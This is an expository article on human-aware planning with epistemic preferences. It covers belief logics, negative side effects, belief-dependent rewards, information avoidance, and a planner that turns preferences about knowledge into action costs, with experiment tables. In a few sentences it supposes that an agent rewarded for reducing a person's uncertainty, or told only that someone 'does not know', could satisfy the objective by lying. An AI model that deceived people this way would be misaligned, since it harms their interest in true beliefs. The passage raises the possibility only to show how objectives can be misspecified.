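# Human preferences over knowledge and belief in AI safety, and the case for human-aware planning

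## Plans, objectives and beliefs

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out sequences of actions leading to a goal. In human-aware planning, the program also takes account of how people understand the task and what they believe about the machine. For example, a household robot might have the goal of a tidy kitchen, with clean dishes in the cupboards and the doors shut. It washes the plates, which used to be in the cupboard by the window, and puts them in the one by the sink because that is closer. Every condition in the goal now holds, but the woman who lives there was out at the time and still believes the plates are by the window. She might not have minded the move if someone had told her about it. The problem is that her belief is now false, and the robot's goal included no condition about her beliefs.

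In *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, Klassen, Muise and McIlraith (2023) propose including such conditions as epistemic preferences. An epistemic preference is a preference about what some agent (a person or a machine) knows or believes, which is desirable to satisfy but not mandatory. Someone writes down what people would like to be known or believed, in the same formal language that describes the plates and cupboards, and the machine takes these preferences into account when planning its task. The robot could then return the plates to their old place, or move them and leave a note. Klassen, Muise and McIlraith also describe a planner that handles such preferences. They argue that epistemic preferences may better represent what humans want and may have benefits for AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing unintended harm.

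### What a planner does

*A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) uses the example of a father who has ordered a birthday present for his daughter. The present is at the post office, and he wants it at home and wrapped by tomorrow. This errand contains all the parts of a planning problem. A *state* is a list of the facts that hold at one moment, such as that the father is at home and the present is at the post office. An *action* has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. To pick up the present, the father must be where it is; afterwards he has it, and it is no longer at the post office. He must have the present before he can wrap it. The *goal* is a condition on the final state. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that ends in a state meeting the goal, where each action's preconditions hold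 when it is performed. Here the plan is to go to the post office, pick up the present, go home and wrap it.

A planning program finds such a sequence by searching. There are usually too many states to map beforehand. With *n* parcels, each either at home or at the post office, there are at least 2ⁿ states, even though the length of the shortest plan grows only in proportion to *n*. Descriptions of actions by their preconditions and effects stay short, and the program can use them to generate only the states that look worth exploring.

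Suppose now that the town has two post offices and the father does not know which of them has the parcel. Bolander has him plan from a *belief state*, the set of all states that might be the actual one (here, two), rather than a single state. The father knows a fact if it holds in every state in the set. He therefore knows that he is at home and that the parcel is at one of the two offices, but not which one. A plan that takes him to both offices works in either state. A better plan branches, sending him to the second office only if the first does not have the parcel. He could also phone a clerk before setting out, which would change only what he knows. This is planning under *partial observability*.

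### Rewards and values

Much of the safety literature uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The standard model there is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the system observes the current state and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on that state and that action. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step. The system learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the total reward as large as it can. A *value function* gives the total reward to expect from a state onwards under a given policy:

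V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards for the successive steps after *s*, E is the average over what might happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Reward and value can differ. For example, a robot that is rewarded only when the kitchen is tidy has received no reward while it stands at the open cupboard with the last plate, but the value of its state is high because it is close to finishing.

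In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent does not see the state. It receives observations that bear on the state, and it must choose its actions based on what it has seen and done so far. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) explain in *Epistemic Side Effects* that V(s) is therefore not well defined, because the agent's choices depend on its history of observations. For example, someone who watched the robot move the plates walks to the sink, while someone who did not watch walks to the window, even though the plates and cupboards are in the same state for both. The paper instead uses a value function with two arguments, V(h, s), taken from Baisero and Amato. The history *h* determines what the agent will do next, and the state *s* determines how the environment will respond.

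They also point out that the reward functions commonly used for both MDPs and POMDPs depend on the state of the environment, not on beliefs. This matters more for the kitchen example than the mathematics of histories does. A robot built on a POMDP needs to track its own uncertainty to earn reward, but someone else's false belief doesn't lower its reward unless she acts on that belief in a way that does.

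### Belief and knowledge

A condition about beliefs needs a definition of belief that a program can check. The usual one goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the foundational text for the logical study of both notions according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019). The definition uses *possible worlds*, in each of which every statement under discussion is either true or false. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds she considers possible. In symbols, Bₐφ ("*a* believes φ") is true at a world *w* if and only if φ is true at every world *w*′ such that Rₐ(w, w′), where the relation Rₐ links *w* to the worlds that *a* considers possible when *w* is the actual one.

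Two worlds differ only in the location of the plates. In w₁ the plates are by the window, and in w₂ they are by the sink. The robot has done its work, so w₂ is the actual world.

- If the woman considers both worlds possible, she has no belief about which cupboard holds the plates, because each answer is false in one of her worlds. She does believe that they are in one of the two.
- If she considers only w₂ possible, she believes, correctly, that they are by the sink.
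- If she considers only w₁ possible, "by the window" is true in every world she considers. She therefore believes it, and it is false.

Each further fact that she is unsure about can double the number of worlds: four for two facts, eight for three.

Knowledge differs from belief in that it must be true. Nobody can know that the plates are by the window when they are not. Logicians guarantee this with a condition on the set of worlds that an agent considers possible. *Reasoning Under the Principle of Maximum Entropy for Modal Logics* (2013) requires this set to include the real world for knowledge, but only to be non-empty for belief. If the set were empty, the agent would believe everything, including contradictions. The systems are called S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief, and both names are common in the planning literature. Both systems assume that agents have perfect insight into their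 own minds, so an agent who believes something also believes that she believes it, and an agent who lacks a belief is aware of lacking it.

Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith use a weaker condition. They require knowledge to be true but leave aside the other conditions philosophers have discussed, such as justification, so a lucky guess counts as knowledge if the guesser believes it. They also apply this rule to each belief separately. Someone who is right about where the plates are but wrong about the cups does not consider the real world possible, so she fails the S5 condition, but by their rule she still knows where the plates are.

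On either account, a person can lose knowledge without changing her mind. Before the robot came, the woman correctly believed that the plates were by the window, so she knew where they were. Then the robot moved them while she was out. Her belief and her reasons for it have not changed, but she no longer knows where the plates are. One can detect this loss only by comparing her beliefs with what is in the cupboards. A system that checked only whether its actions had changed anyone's beliefs would miss it.

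The possible-worlds definition is well known for making agents far better reasoners than people are. If something is true in all of an agent's worlds, so is everything that follows from it logically, and the agent believes all of that as well. People fail to draw inferences, hold conflicting beliefs, and forget things, as Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith acknowledge. A planner that relies on the definition will sometimes treat a user as believing a conclusion she has not reached.

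### Beliefs about beliefs

In every possible world, each agent has her own set of worlds that she considers possible, so the definition already covers beliefs about beliefs. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this nesting with a dinner appointment. Ann e-mails Bob a date for dinner, and he reads the message. Bob now knows the date and knows that Ann knows it. Ann does not know that Bob knows, because in one of the worlds she considers possible he has not read the message. If Bob replies, Ann learns that he knows when she reads the reply, but he cannot be sure that she has read it. Each further message leaves its sender with the same sort of doubt, whereas a phone call removes the doubt at every level at once.

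In psychology, *theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and desires to others and to use these attributions in reasoning. Psychologists look for it in young children with the false-belief test. In a common version, the child watches a doll put a marble in a basket and leave. A second doll moves the marble to a box. The first doll comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where the first doll will look for the marble. To answer "in the basket" rather than "in the box", the child has to distinguish where the doll believes the marble is from where it actually is. The test requires a false belief because, if the doll's belief were true, the child could answer correctly just by knowing where the marble was.

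The kitchen example has the same structure, with the plates in place of the marble and the woman in place of the doll who left. To predict that she will go to the window, a robot needs to represent what an absent person misses. Bolander describes a representation in which an action that some people cannot see consists of two events, the one that really takes place and one in which nothing happens. People in the room register the real event, while those elsewhere think nothing happened. The worlds that the absent people consider possible therefore stay the same while the facts change, and a belief that used to be true becomes false.

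With actions described this way, a program can choose between plans by how they affect people's beliefs. Suppose the father wants the present to be a surprise, so he adds to his goal that his daughter must not know he has it. This is an *epistemic goal*, a state of knowledge or belief that the plan must bring about, so it is stricter than a preference. If she is at home, the original plan no longer works because she would see him wrapping the present, so he has to wrap it at the post office.

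### Objectives that leave things out

A designer could deal with the plates by adding a line about them to the robot's goal, but would have to do the same for everything else the robot might disrupt. AI safety researchers knew of this problem before anyone applied it to beliefs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, and the quickest route goes through the vase, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract reward for that, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and listing every possible disruption in advance may not be feasible.

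An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment implies indifference to the rest, so the system will favour a major disruption if it brings even a tiny gain on the task. Such an objective is *underspecified*, and the harm it permits is a *negative side effect*. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average because the current state of the environment may reflect what people want. They suggested that the designer should have specified something closer to doing the task within the limits of common sense, which nobody knows how to express as a formula.

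The problem is clearest in a planner without preferences, which may treat all plans that reach the goal as equally good, apart from their action costs. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, gave the planner a preference against each side effect that might do harm, all of them physical. Epistemic preferences extend this approach to people's beliefs, but someone still has to decide which of a person's many beliefs matter, even when they are only about her own kitchen.

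*Value learning* is an attempt to avoid having to list what people want. The system instead infers it from their behaviour, feedback or instructions. In one version, inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes what somebody does and looks for a reward function that would make those actions sensible.

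## What it is to have a preference about knowledge or belief

A system that infers what people want by fitting a reward function can find only the preferences that the function can express, and a function of the physical state cannot express some that people have. Suppose Ruth has had a blood test for a hereditary disease. The laboratory has sent the result to the software assistant that handles her post and bills, and she has not looked at it yet. She may want to know the result or prefer not to, and she may want her brother Paul to know it but not her employer. These preferences are about who knows the result, and the result is the same whichever she has.

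### Kinds of epistemic preference

A person with an epistemic preference can prefer one situation to another, even when the two are physically alike, because somebody knows or believes different things in them.

Some of Ruth's preferences concern her own beliefs and some concern other people's. In an example from Klassen and colleagues, someone who changes her bank account password may prefer that others not know the new password or, more strictly, that they not know she changed it. Similarly, Ruth's employer could know that she took the test without knowing the result, and she may have wanted to keep the test itself private. Her preferences can also be about beliefs about beliefs. She may want Paul to know that she has seen the result, so that he feels free to bring it up.

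Epistemic preferences also differ in how they relate to the truth. The table shows when Ruth would get what she wants under three preferences about her own beliefs.

| What Ruth wants | She believes the truth | She believes something false | She has no belief either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know whether she has the disease | Yes | No | No |
| To have no belief about it | No | No | Yes |
| To believe that she is healthy | Only if she is healthy | Only if she is ill | No |

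The middle row needs careful wording. If Ruth says she would rather not know, a designer might record this as "Ruth does not know the result". Someone with a false belief does not know the result either, so an assistant could satisfy that condition by lying to her. She presumably wanted to be left without an answer.

Finally, Ruth may value a belief for itself or for what it leads to. If she wants the result only so that she can decide about treatment, her preference is instrumental, and she would lose interest if her doctor were going to prescribe the same drug whatever the result. If she would still want to know, she values the knowledge for itself. Likewise, she may want to keep the result from her employer because she fears losing her job, or because she thinks it is none of the employer's business. A law against dismissing people for their test results would remove only the first reason.

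### Being healthy, believing it and knowing it

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone connected to it would float in a tank, convinced that she was writing a great novel. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to connect, because we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them.

The same distinction applies to Ruth's health. Suppose that she is ill, and that a kind relative forges a letter saying she is healthy.

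- If she wants to be healthy, the letter does nothing for her.
- If she wants to believe that she is healthy, the letter gives her what she wants.
- If she wants to know that she is healthy, the letter fails, because what she believes is false.

Wanting to know *whether* she is healthy is different again, since bad news would satisfy it.

These preferences can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Suppose one person assigns 5 points to being healthy and 2 to believing that she is, and another assigns 7 points to knowing that she is healthy and nothing to health or belief alone. If both are healthy and believe it, each scores 7. If both are ill but believe the forged letter, the first scores 2 and the second scores 0, so only this case shows whether each of them values a comforting false belief.

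The thought experiment establishes that a person can coherently want to have something, not just to believe that she has it. It is weaker evidence of how much people care about the truth, because someone might refuse the machine for other reasons, such as expecting it to break down or not wanting to abandon her family.

### Why a reward on physical states is not enough

Ruth's assistant earns 6 points for paying the laboratory's bill and 4 for filing the result. It can do both jobs silently, or do both and also read the result aloud to Ruth. The bill and the file end up in the same condition either way, so each plan scores 10. Changing the point values cannot help, because any function of the physical state gives the same state the same value, and so cannot give a higher score to the plan Ruth would prefer. If the assistant loses a point for the time it takes to speak to her, the silent plan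 scores higher, 10 to 9, even if she badly wants to know the result.

The designer could instead reward the act of telling her. The assistant would earn points for repeating what she already knew, and none if she had learned the result from her doctor. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010) describe a similar difficulty in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*. A robot that has to find out where a hidden object is may succeed without seeing it, by searching every location but one. No single state or action marks the moment it knows. The designer could put the whole history of actions and observations into the state, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially, and twenty yes-or-no observations already allow more than a million.

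It is simpler to add the belief itself to the state, which then has two parts, the physical facts and what Ruth believes. If she wants to know, the assistant gets 3 extra points when she believes the truth, so telling her scores 13 and silence scores 10. If she would rather not know, the assistant loses 3 points when she believes the truth, so telling her scores 7 and silence still scores 10. Ruth's beliefs may already be part of the physical state, since they are in her brain. But the assistant's description of the world covered bills and files, and extending it to cover the relevant facts about her brain amounts to adding her beliefs.

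### Belief-dependent rewards

POMDPs already do part of this. The agent can summarise everything it has observed as a probability for each possible state, and then plan as if that set of probabilities, written *b*, were itself the state. Its reward at *b* is

ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) r(s, a),

the average of the ordinary rewards *r* for action *a*, weighted by how likely each state is. Beliefs appear in the formula, but only as weights on physical rewards. Being certain earns nothing in itself.

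Araya-López and colleagues allow ρ to be a function of the belief directly, which makes it a belief-dependent reward. One of their examples uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

ρ(b) = log₂|S| + Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s),

where |S| is the number of possible states. With two states, "ill" and "healthy", an agent that gives each a probability of one half earns 0. An agent that is 90% sure of one of them earns about 0.53, and an agent that is certain earns 1. Designers can combine this with ordinary goals. *Measurement Simplification in ρ-POMDP with Performance Guarantees* (2023) writes the reward as a sum of a part that depends on the belief and a part that depends on the state. The extension is a real one, because some problems with rewards on beliefs have no ordinary equivalent. According to *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024), not every decision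 problem defined on beliefs yields the best policy for some POMDP.

Belief-dependent rewards seem to be useful in some cases even when the preference behind them is purely instrumental. Araya-López and colleagues consider the objection that such rewards are unnecessary, because acquiring information is always a means to something else and a properly specified problem would reward that instead. They reply that designers often separate looking for information from using it. Someone who sends a robot to explore or monitor an area may not know what it will find, and so cannot say in advance what the findings will be used for.

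Their rewards concern the agent's own beliefs, whereas Ruth's assistant needs one that concerns hers. Chitnis, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2018) built a reward of this sort in *Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains*. Their example is a rescue robot at a disaster site that its human operator cannot see. The operator wants to hear about victims but probably not about every pile of rubble. Each state in the model is a pair, the robot's belief about the site and the operator's belief about it. At every step the robot acts and may also send the operator one fact, along with the probability that it assigns to that fact. The operator scores the message by how far it reduces her *weighted entropy*,

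S_w(p) = −Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where the weight wᵢ is larger for the possibilities she cares about. If Ruth gave a weight of 3 to both possible answers about the disease and 0 to those about her blood group, settling an even chance of disease would score 3 (with logarithms to base 2). Telling her the blood group would score nothing.

The robot uses these scores only to choose among plans that do equally well at the rescue. It can also learn the operator's weights by sometimes sending her a random fact and seeing how she scores it. Chitnis and colleagues found that the method worked in simulated search tasks. It would suit Ruth less well, because the weights cannot be negative and so can mark a fact as uninteresting but not as unwelcome. The assistant might also send her test result as a random fact, and it could not take that back.

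The entropy reward also creates a problem with truth when it is applied to someone else's beliefs instead of the agent's own. It gives the same 1 point for certainty whether the belief is true or false. This does little harm when an agent is reducing its own uncertainty, because it has to update on what it observes and cannot simply decide to be certain. Another person's uncertainty is easier to remove, because a confident lie is enough. The robot in Chitnis and colleagues' model cannot lie, but only because it must send the probability it actually assigns; the operator's score does not penalise falsehood. Klassen and colleagues mention a "human-certainty" reward, proposed by Wang and co-authors in 2020, that rewards an agent for reducing a person's uncertainty. An agent with this reward and a free choice of words would have no reason to prefer the truth. If Ruth wants to know whether she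 is ill, the reward has to compare her belief with the facts, or at least with the assistant's best estimate of them.

### Refusing free information

It may seem odd to want less information. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) explains that in the standard economic analysis, information is valuable only to the extent that it leads to better decisions, and useless information does no harm because people can ignore it.

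A theorem that bears the name of the statistician I. J. Good makes this precise. It says that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who chooses whatever maximises that utility and who updates her probabilities correctly. Let u(a, s) be her utility from taking action *a* when the state is *s*. If she decides now, the best she can expect is

maxₐ Σₛ P(s) u(a, s).

If she makes an observation *o* before deciding, she can expect

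Σₒ P(o) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | o) u(a, s).

Looking cannot be worse than not looking, because whatever *o* turns out to be, she could ignore it and take the action she would have taken anyway, which gives her the same expected result. She gains if some observation would make a different action better.

Suppose Ruth has a 20% chance of having the disease, and a drug treats it but has side effects. Her utility is 100 if she is healthy and untreated, 90 if she is healthy and takes the drug, 60 if she is ill and takes it, and 0 if she is ill and untreated. Without the test result, her expected utility is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 with the drug and 0.8 × 100 = 80 without it, so she takes it. With the result, she takes the drug only if she is ill, which raises her expected utility to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92, so seeing the result is worth 8 to her.

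Real people nevertheless refuse free information. Golman and colleagues reserve the term *active avoidance* for cases where someone knows the information is available and would avoid it even if it were free. In one experiment they review, by Ganguly and Tasoff, 5% of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they had herpes simplex virus 1, and 16% did so for virus 2, which is sexually transmitted and which most of them considered more serious. Sullivan, Lansky and Drake surveyed more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Of those who had taken a test, 18% did not return for the result. Among these, 23%, or about 4% of everyone tested, said they were afraid to get it, and most of the people who did not return stayed away for other reasons.

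Some people avoid information because ignorance is useful. A union leader may not ask the workers whether they would accept management's first offer, so that she can bargain with real uncertainty. A speaker may avoid watching a recording of his last talk in case it ruins his confidence for the next one. Such cases do not show that anyone values ignorance for itself. Strategy is a less likely explanation when people give up $10 to avoid a private test result, particularly if more of them do so when the test is for a more frightening virus.

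Good's theorem does not apply to people who care about their beliefs as such, because u(a, s) depends only on what they do and the state of the world. Ruth can ignore the result when she chooses a treatment, but she cannot undo having seen it. Golman and colleagues describe a model by the economists Caplin and Leahy (2001) in which utility comes from psychological states, including beliefs about how likely future outcomes are, as well as present material conditions.

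Adding dread to Ruth's example shows when this makes a difference. Suppose she would feel dread of 60 if she were certain she is ill, and none if she were certain she is healthy. If her dread is proportional to the probability of illness, it gives her no reason to refuse the result, because she already suffers 0.2 × 60 = 12 and would suffer 12 on average after looking. But suppose a 20% chance of illness causes her dread of only 2. Then she can expect 84 − 2 = 82 without the result and 92 − 12 = 80 with it, so she does better to leave it unread, even though it would improve her treatment.

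Ruth's utility from belief is *concave*, meaning that she gets more utility from an intermediate belief than she would get on average from the extremes. Araya-López and colleagues consider only *convex* rewards, which have the opposite shape and are highest near certainty, because their solution methods depend on convexity. These rewards suit people who want to know, so a designer who wanted to respect Ruth's wish for ignorance would need another method.

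Concavity cannot fully explain people's preferences about information either. Golman and colleagues point out that it predicts far more avoidance than researchers observe. In an experiment by Eliaz and Schotter, participants paid to find out a fact even though the same choice was best whatever the answer. Eliaz and Spiegler identified a further problem with models of anxiety such as Caplin and Leahy's. These models predict that someone who dislikes information will dislike it regardless of what she already suspects. But avoidance is more common among people who expect bad news. For instance, women whose breast cancer symptoms are getting worse wait longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms are steady or disappearing.

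People may also be wrong about how they will feel. Golman and colleagues note that knowing the worst often causes less anxiety than suspecting it. Ruth's figure of 60 is her forecast, and if the true figure were 40, she would do better to look, by 84 to 82. Golman and colleagues still regard the pleasure and pain people get from their beliefs as a legitimate part of their welfare.

### Preferences held under imperfect knowledge

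A preference about knowledge is easy to confuse with a preference that somebody has while lacking knowledge. Naumov and Ovchinnikova (2023) study the latter in *An epistemic logic of preferences*. In their example, Alex is going to buy fruit but does not know the prices. He likes cantaloupes best if they are on sale and least if they are not, and at equal prices he likes apples better than bananas. When he sees that cantaloupes are at the regular price, he prefers apples to cantaloupes. He still has no preference between apples and bananas, because he would choose bananas if they were on sale and apples were not. When he then learns that apples are on sale, he prefers them to bananas whatever the bananas cost.

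In their logic, an agent prefers φ to ψ if, among the worlds she cannot tell apart from the actual one, she ranks every world where φ is true above every world where ψ is true. Ruth's four outcomes show how strict this is. Before she looks, she does not prefer taking the drug, because being ill and treated (60) is worse than being healthy and untreated (100). She does not prefer going without it either, because being ill and untreated (0) is worse than being healthy and treated (90). Taking the drug already has the higher expected utility, 84 against 80, but this logic has no probabilities. Once she learns that she is ill, only 60 and 0 are left to compare, and she prefers the drug. Her ranking of the four outcomes has not changed, and it contains nothing about what she knows.

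Naumov and Ovchinnikova acknowledge that the definition has some strange consequences. For example, once Alex learns that he has a terminal disease, he counts as preferring death to survival. He no longer considers any world possible in which he survives, so no such world can be better than the ones in which he dies.

For the same reason, the logic cannot usefully express Ruth's wish to know her result. Its language allows the formula "Ruth prefers knowing to not knowing", but the definition compares only worlds that she cannot tell apart, and she knows the same things in all of them. It therefore never compares a world where she knows the result with one where she does not, so the formula and its reverse are both automatically true. The logic can usefully express her wish that Paul should know when she is unsure whether he has heard, because she then has worlds of both kinds to rank.

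## How a planner can optimise for what people know

Unlike this logic, a planner can compare a plan after which Ruth knows her result with one after which she does not. It does this by comparing the states in which the plans end, provided that each state includes a record of what people believe. In *Planning with Epistemic Preferences* (2023), Klassen, Muise and McIlraith show how to do this with existing software. They translate a problem about beliefs into an ordinary planning problem, and then translate the preferences into action costs, so that an ordinary planner can look for the plan with the lowest total cost. Their workshop paper, *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, presents the same method and experiments.

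### Beliefs as a list of statements

The method builds on a planner called RP-MEP, short for "restricted perspectival multi-agent epistemic planning", which Muise, Belle and colleagues (2021) describe in *Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning*. RP-MEP does not store possible worlds. A state is a list of statements, each built by this rule:

φ ::= p | ¬p | Bᵢφ | ◇ᵢφ

Here *p* is a basic fact, such as that a cup is in the kitchen. As before, Bᵢφ means that agent *i* believes φ, while ◇ᵢφ means that *i* considers φ possible, that is, does not believe that φ is false. Statements of this form are called *restricted modal literals*. Two examples are "Alice believes that the cup is in the kitchen" and "Alice considers it possible that Bob believes the cup is not in the kitchen".

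Statements on the list cannot use "or". The list can record that someone considers each of two cupboards a possible place for the plates, but not that she believes they are in one of the two. Because of this restriction, any restricted modal literal that follows from a consistent list follows from a single statement on the list, so a program can quickly check whether a condition holds.

The planner is "perspectival" because the whole list belongs to the *root agent*, the one agent the program is planning for. If the root agent is a robot, written *r*, every statement has an implicit Bᵣ in front of it. The robot believes that the cup is in the kitchen, and it believes that Alice believes this. The state contains no separate record of where the cup really is.

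The designer also sets a limit *d* on how deeply beliefs can be nested, since otherwise the list of possible statements would be infinite. At each new level, each of *n* agents can either believe or consider possible every statement from the level below, which multiplies the number of statements by 2n. A single fact and its negation therefore give

2 × (1 + 2n + (2n)² + … + (2n)ᵈ)

statements. With five agents and a depth of 5, that is 222,222. Muise and colleagues report 222,262 for a test problem of this size with one secret; the other 40 are the same in number however many agents there are and however deep the nesting. Their program took almost half an hour to write out the problem, and the planner then ran out of memory trying to solve it. With three agents and a depth of 1, there were only 54 statements and the planner needed a few hundredths of a second. They add that most of the interesting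 uses they have found need a depth of only 1 or 2.

### From beliefs to ordinary facts

Muise and colleagues' program turns every possible statement into a separate yes-or-no fact. An ordinary planner can then handle "Alice believes that the cup is in the kitchen" exactly as it handles "the door is shut". But an ordinary planner has no rules about belief, and could end up with Alice believing both that the cup is in the kitchen and that it is not. The program prevents this by adding effects to the actions. Suppose the robot tells Alice that the cup is in the kitchen. The designer writes one effect, that Alice believes it, and the program adds three more:

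- Alice now considers it possible that the cup is in the kitchen.
- She no longer believes that it is not there.
- She no longer considers it possible that it is not there.

Alice may believe what the robot tells her only if she trusts it, and the robot may not know whether she does. In that case, after telling her, the robot stops assuming that she is unconvinced but does not conclude that she is convinced. Each action also has a condition that Alice must meet to notice it, such as being in the room. If the robot believes that she meets the condition, the program applies the action's effects to her beliefs too. Otherwise it leaves her beliefs unchanged.

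The planner assumes that it controls everyone. Muise and colleagues do not model other agents acting unpredictably or unobserved, so a plan can contain steps for Alice and Bob to carry out, but it cannot account for Bob wandering into the kitchen on his own.

### Weights and costs

Klassen and colleagues add a list of preferences to such a problem. Each preference is a pair (ψᵢ, rᵢ), where ψᵢ is a set of statements that should all hold at the end and rᵢ is a number saying how much this matters. A plan must still reach the goal. Among the plans that do, the optimal one has the highest value of

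Σ rᵢ, taken over every *i* for which ψᵢ holds in the final state.

Unlike the operator's weights in Chitnis and colleagues' rescue robot, these weights can be negative, so a designer can mark a belief as unwelcome.

Suppose a robot has to move a cup from the living room to the kitchen. Alice and Bob are both elsewhere and think the cup is in the living room. The designer gives a weight of 3 to Alice knowing the cup's new location and a weight of 2 to Bob not knowing it.

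| Plan | Alice knows (3) | Bob does not know (2) | Score | Weight missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the cup silently | No | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| Move it and announce this to both | Yes | No | 3 | 2 |
| Move it and tell Alice alone | Yes | Yes | 5 | 0 |

The robot should tell Alice alone. If it can't tell her without Bob hearing, it should still tell her, because it matters more that Alice knows than that Bob doesn't.

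Many planners cannot maximise a score but can minimise the total cost of a plan's actions. As the last column of the table shows, the score and the missed weight always add up to 5, so the plan that misses the least weight also scores highest. A program can therefore add a bookkeeping action for each preference at the end of the plan. The action costs zero if the preference holds and the preference's weight if it doesn't. Klassen and colleagues essentially use an established translation of this kind, by Keyder and Geffner (2009).

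Their Theorem 2 shows that a sequence of actions is an optimal plan for the original problem, which involves beliefs, if and only if the translated sequence is an optimal plan for the translated problem, which involves only ordinary facts. The proof relies on Muise and colleagues' earlier result that a sequence reaches a goal about beliefs if and only if its translation reaches the translated goal. Klassen and colleagues translate preferences in the same way as goals, so they can apply this result to each preference as if it were the goal. A plan and its translation therefore satisfy the same preferences and have the same score, so if one is optimal, the other is too. The theorem does not guarantee that a planner will find the best plan in a reasonable time, or that the robot's picture of Alice's beliefs is correct.

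### Four generic types of preference

A designer can write preferences one at a time, as in the cup example. A program can also generate them, for example one for each combination of agent and fact. Klassen and colleagues define four types of preference that can be generated this way. In the table, ℓ is any basic fact or its negation, and *i* is any agent other than the machine.

| Type | In symbols | In words |
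|---|---|---|
| Truth | Bᵣℓ ∧ BᵣBᵢℓ | The machine believes ℓ, and believes that *i* believes it too |
| Misconception | Bᵣ¬ℓ ∧ BᵣBᵢℓ | The machine believes that ℓ is false and that *i* believes it |
| Oblivious | Bᵣ◇ᵢℓ | The machine believes that *i* considers ℓ possible |
| Conscious | BᵣBᵢℓ | The machine believes that *i* believes ℓ |

These can express what Ruth might want to know or believe about her blood test. If she wants to know whether she has the disease, her assistant needs two truth preferences of equal weight, one for "ill" and one for "healthy", because the language has no "or" to join them. If she wants to believe that she is healthy, it needs a conscious preference for "healthy", which a forged letter would satisfy.

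Ruth's wish to have no belief either way is easier to get wrong. The assistant has to require both that she considers illness possible and that she considers health possible, and a single preference can include both statements. An oblivious preference for "ill" is not enough, despite its name, because someone who is certain that she is ill also considers illness possible, and so satisfies that preference.

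### What the experiments found

Klassen and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of problem from Muise and colleagues' paper. In Corridor, one agent has a secret and can walk between rooms making true or false announcements, which everyone nearby believes. In Grapevine, every agent has a secret and can move and make true or false announcements, but agents do not accept anything that contradicts what they already believe. The root agent knows all the secrets from the start. The program generated every preference of one type, each with a weight of 1, and excluded some facts that everyone always knows. The depth was always 1, and LAMA, an existing planner, was limited to 30 seconds of search.

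The table shows results for four of the nine problems. Corridor-7 has seven agents besides the root agent, and Grapevine-8-4 has eight, with four conditions in its goal. Each entry gives the number of steps in the plan and the number of preferences it satisfied. An asterisk marks a result that Klassen and colleagues know is not the best possible.

| Problem | Goal only | Truth | Misconception | Oblivious | Conscious |
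|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor-7 | 5 steps | 8 steps, 5/14 | 9 steps, 4/14 | 6 steps, 8/14 | 7 steps, 7/14 |
| Grapevine-4-8 | 11 steps | 14 steps, 12/32 | 13 steps, 8/32 | 13 steps, 20/32 | 12 steps, 16/32 |
| Grapevine-8-4 | 5 steps | 17 steps, 37/128* | 15 steps, 28/128* | 15 steps, 116/128 | 13 steps, 26/128* |
| Grapevine-8-8 | 7 steps | 32 steps, 60/128 | 27 steps, 52/128 | 13 steps, 112/128 | 18 steps, 28/128* |

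In Grapevine-8-8, the planner reached the goal in 7 steps when it had no preferences to satisfy. With truth preferences, its plan had 32 steps and satisfied 60 of the 128 preferences. No plan could have satisfied more than 64. For each pairing of the 8 agents with the 8 secrets, the program generates one preference that the agent correctly believe the secret and another that she correctly believe its negation, and an agent with consistent beliefs cannot believe both. The same limit of one half applies to the misconception and conscious types.

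The planner probably didn't cause the shortfall of four from 64 either. In the versions with four agents, where the maximum is 16, the plans satisfied 15, 14 and 12 truth preferences as the goal grew from two conditions to four and then eight. The number of misconception preferences satisfied fell by the same amounts, from 11 to 10 to 8. Both declines would happen if half of the conditions in each goal required someone to believe a truth and the other half a falsehood.

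Oblivious preferences have no such ceiling, since an agent with no view about a secret considers it possible both that it is true and that it is false. Their high scores are weak evidence about the planner, because most of these preferences are already satisfied at the start. In the eight-agent problems, each agent initially believes only her own secret. She satisfies one of the two preferences about that secret and both preferences about each of the other seven, which makes 15 per agent and 120 altogether. With two, four and eight conditions in the goal, the plans scored 118, 116 and 112, losing one point from the starting score for each condition. We would expect this if the planner kept agents ignorant of everything the goal did not require them to learn.

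The search was less reliable in the larger problems. Six of the twelve results with eight agents are known to fall short of the best plan. In the table's results for Grapevine-8-8, for example, the planner satisfied 28 conscious preferences. The 32-step plan it found for truth preferences would have satisfied at least 60, because anyone who correctly believes something also believes it.

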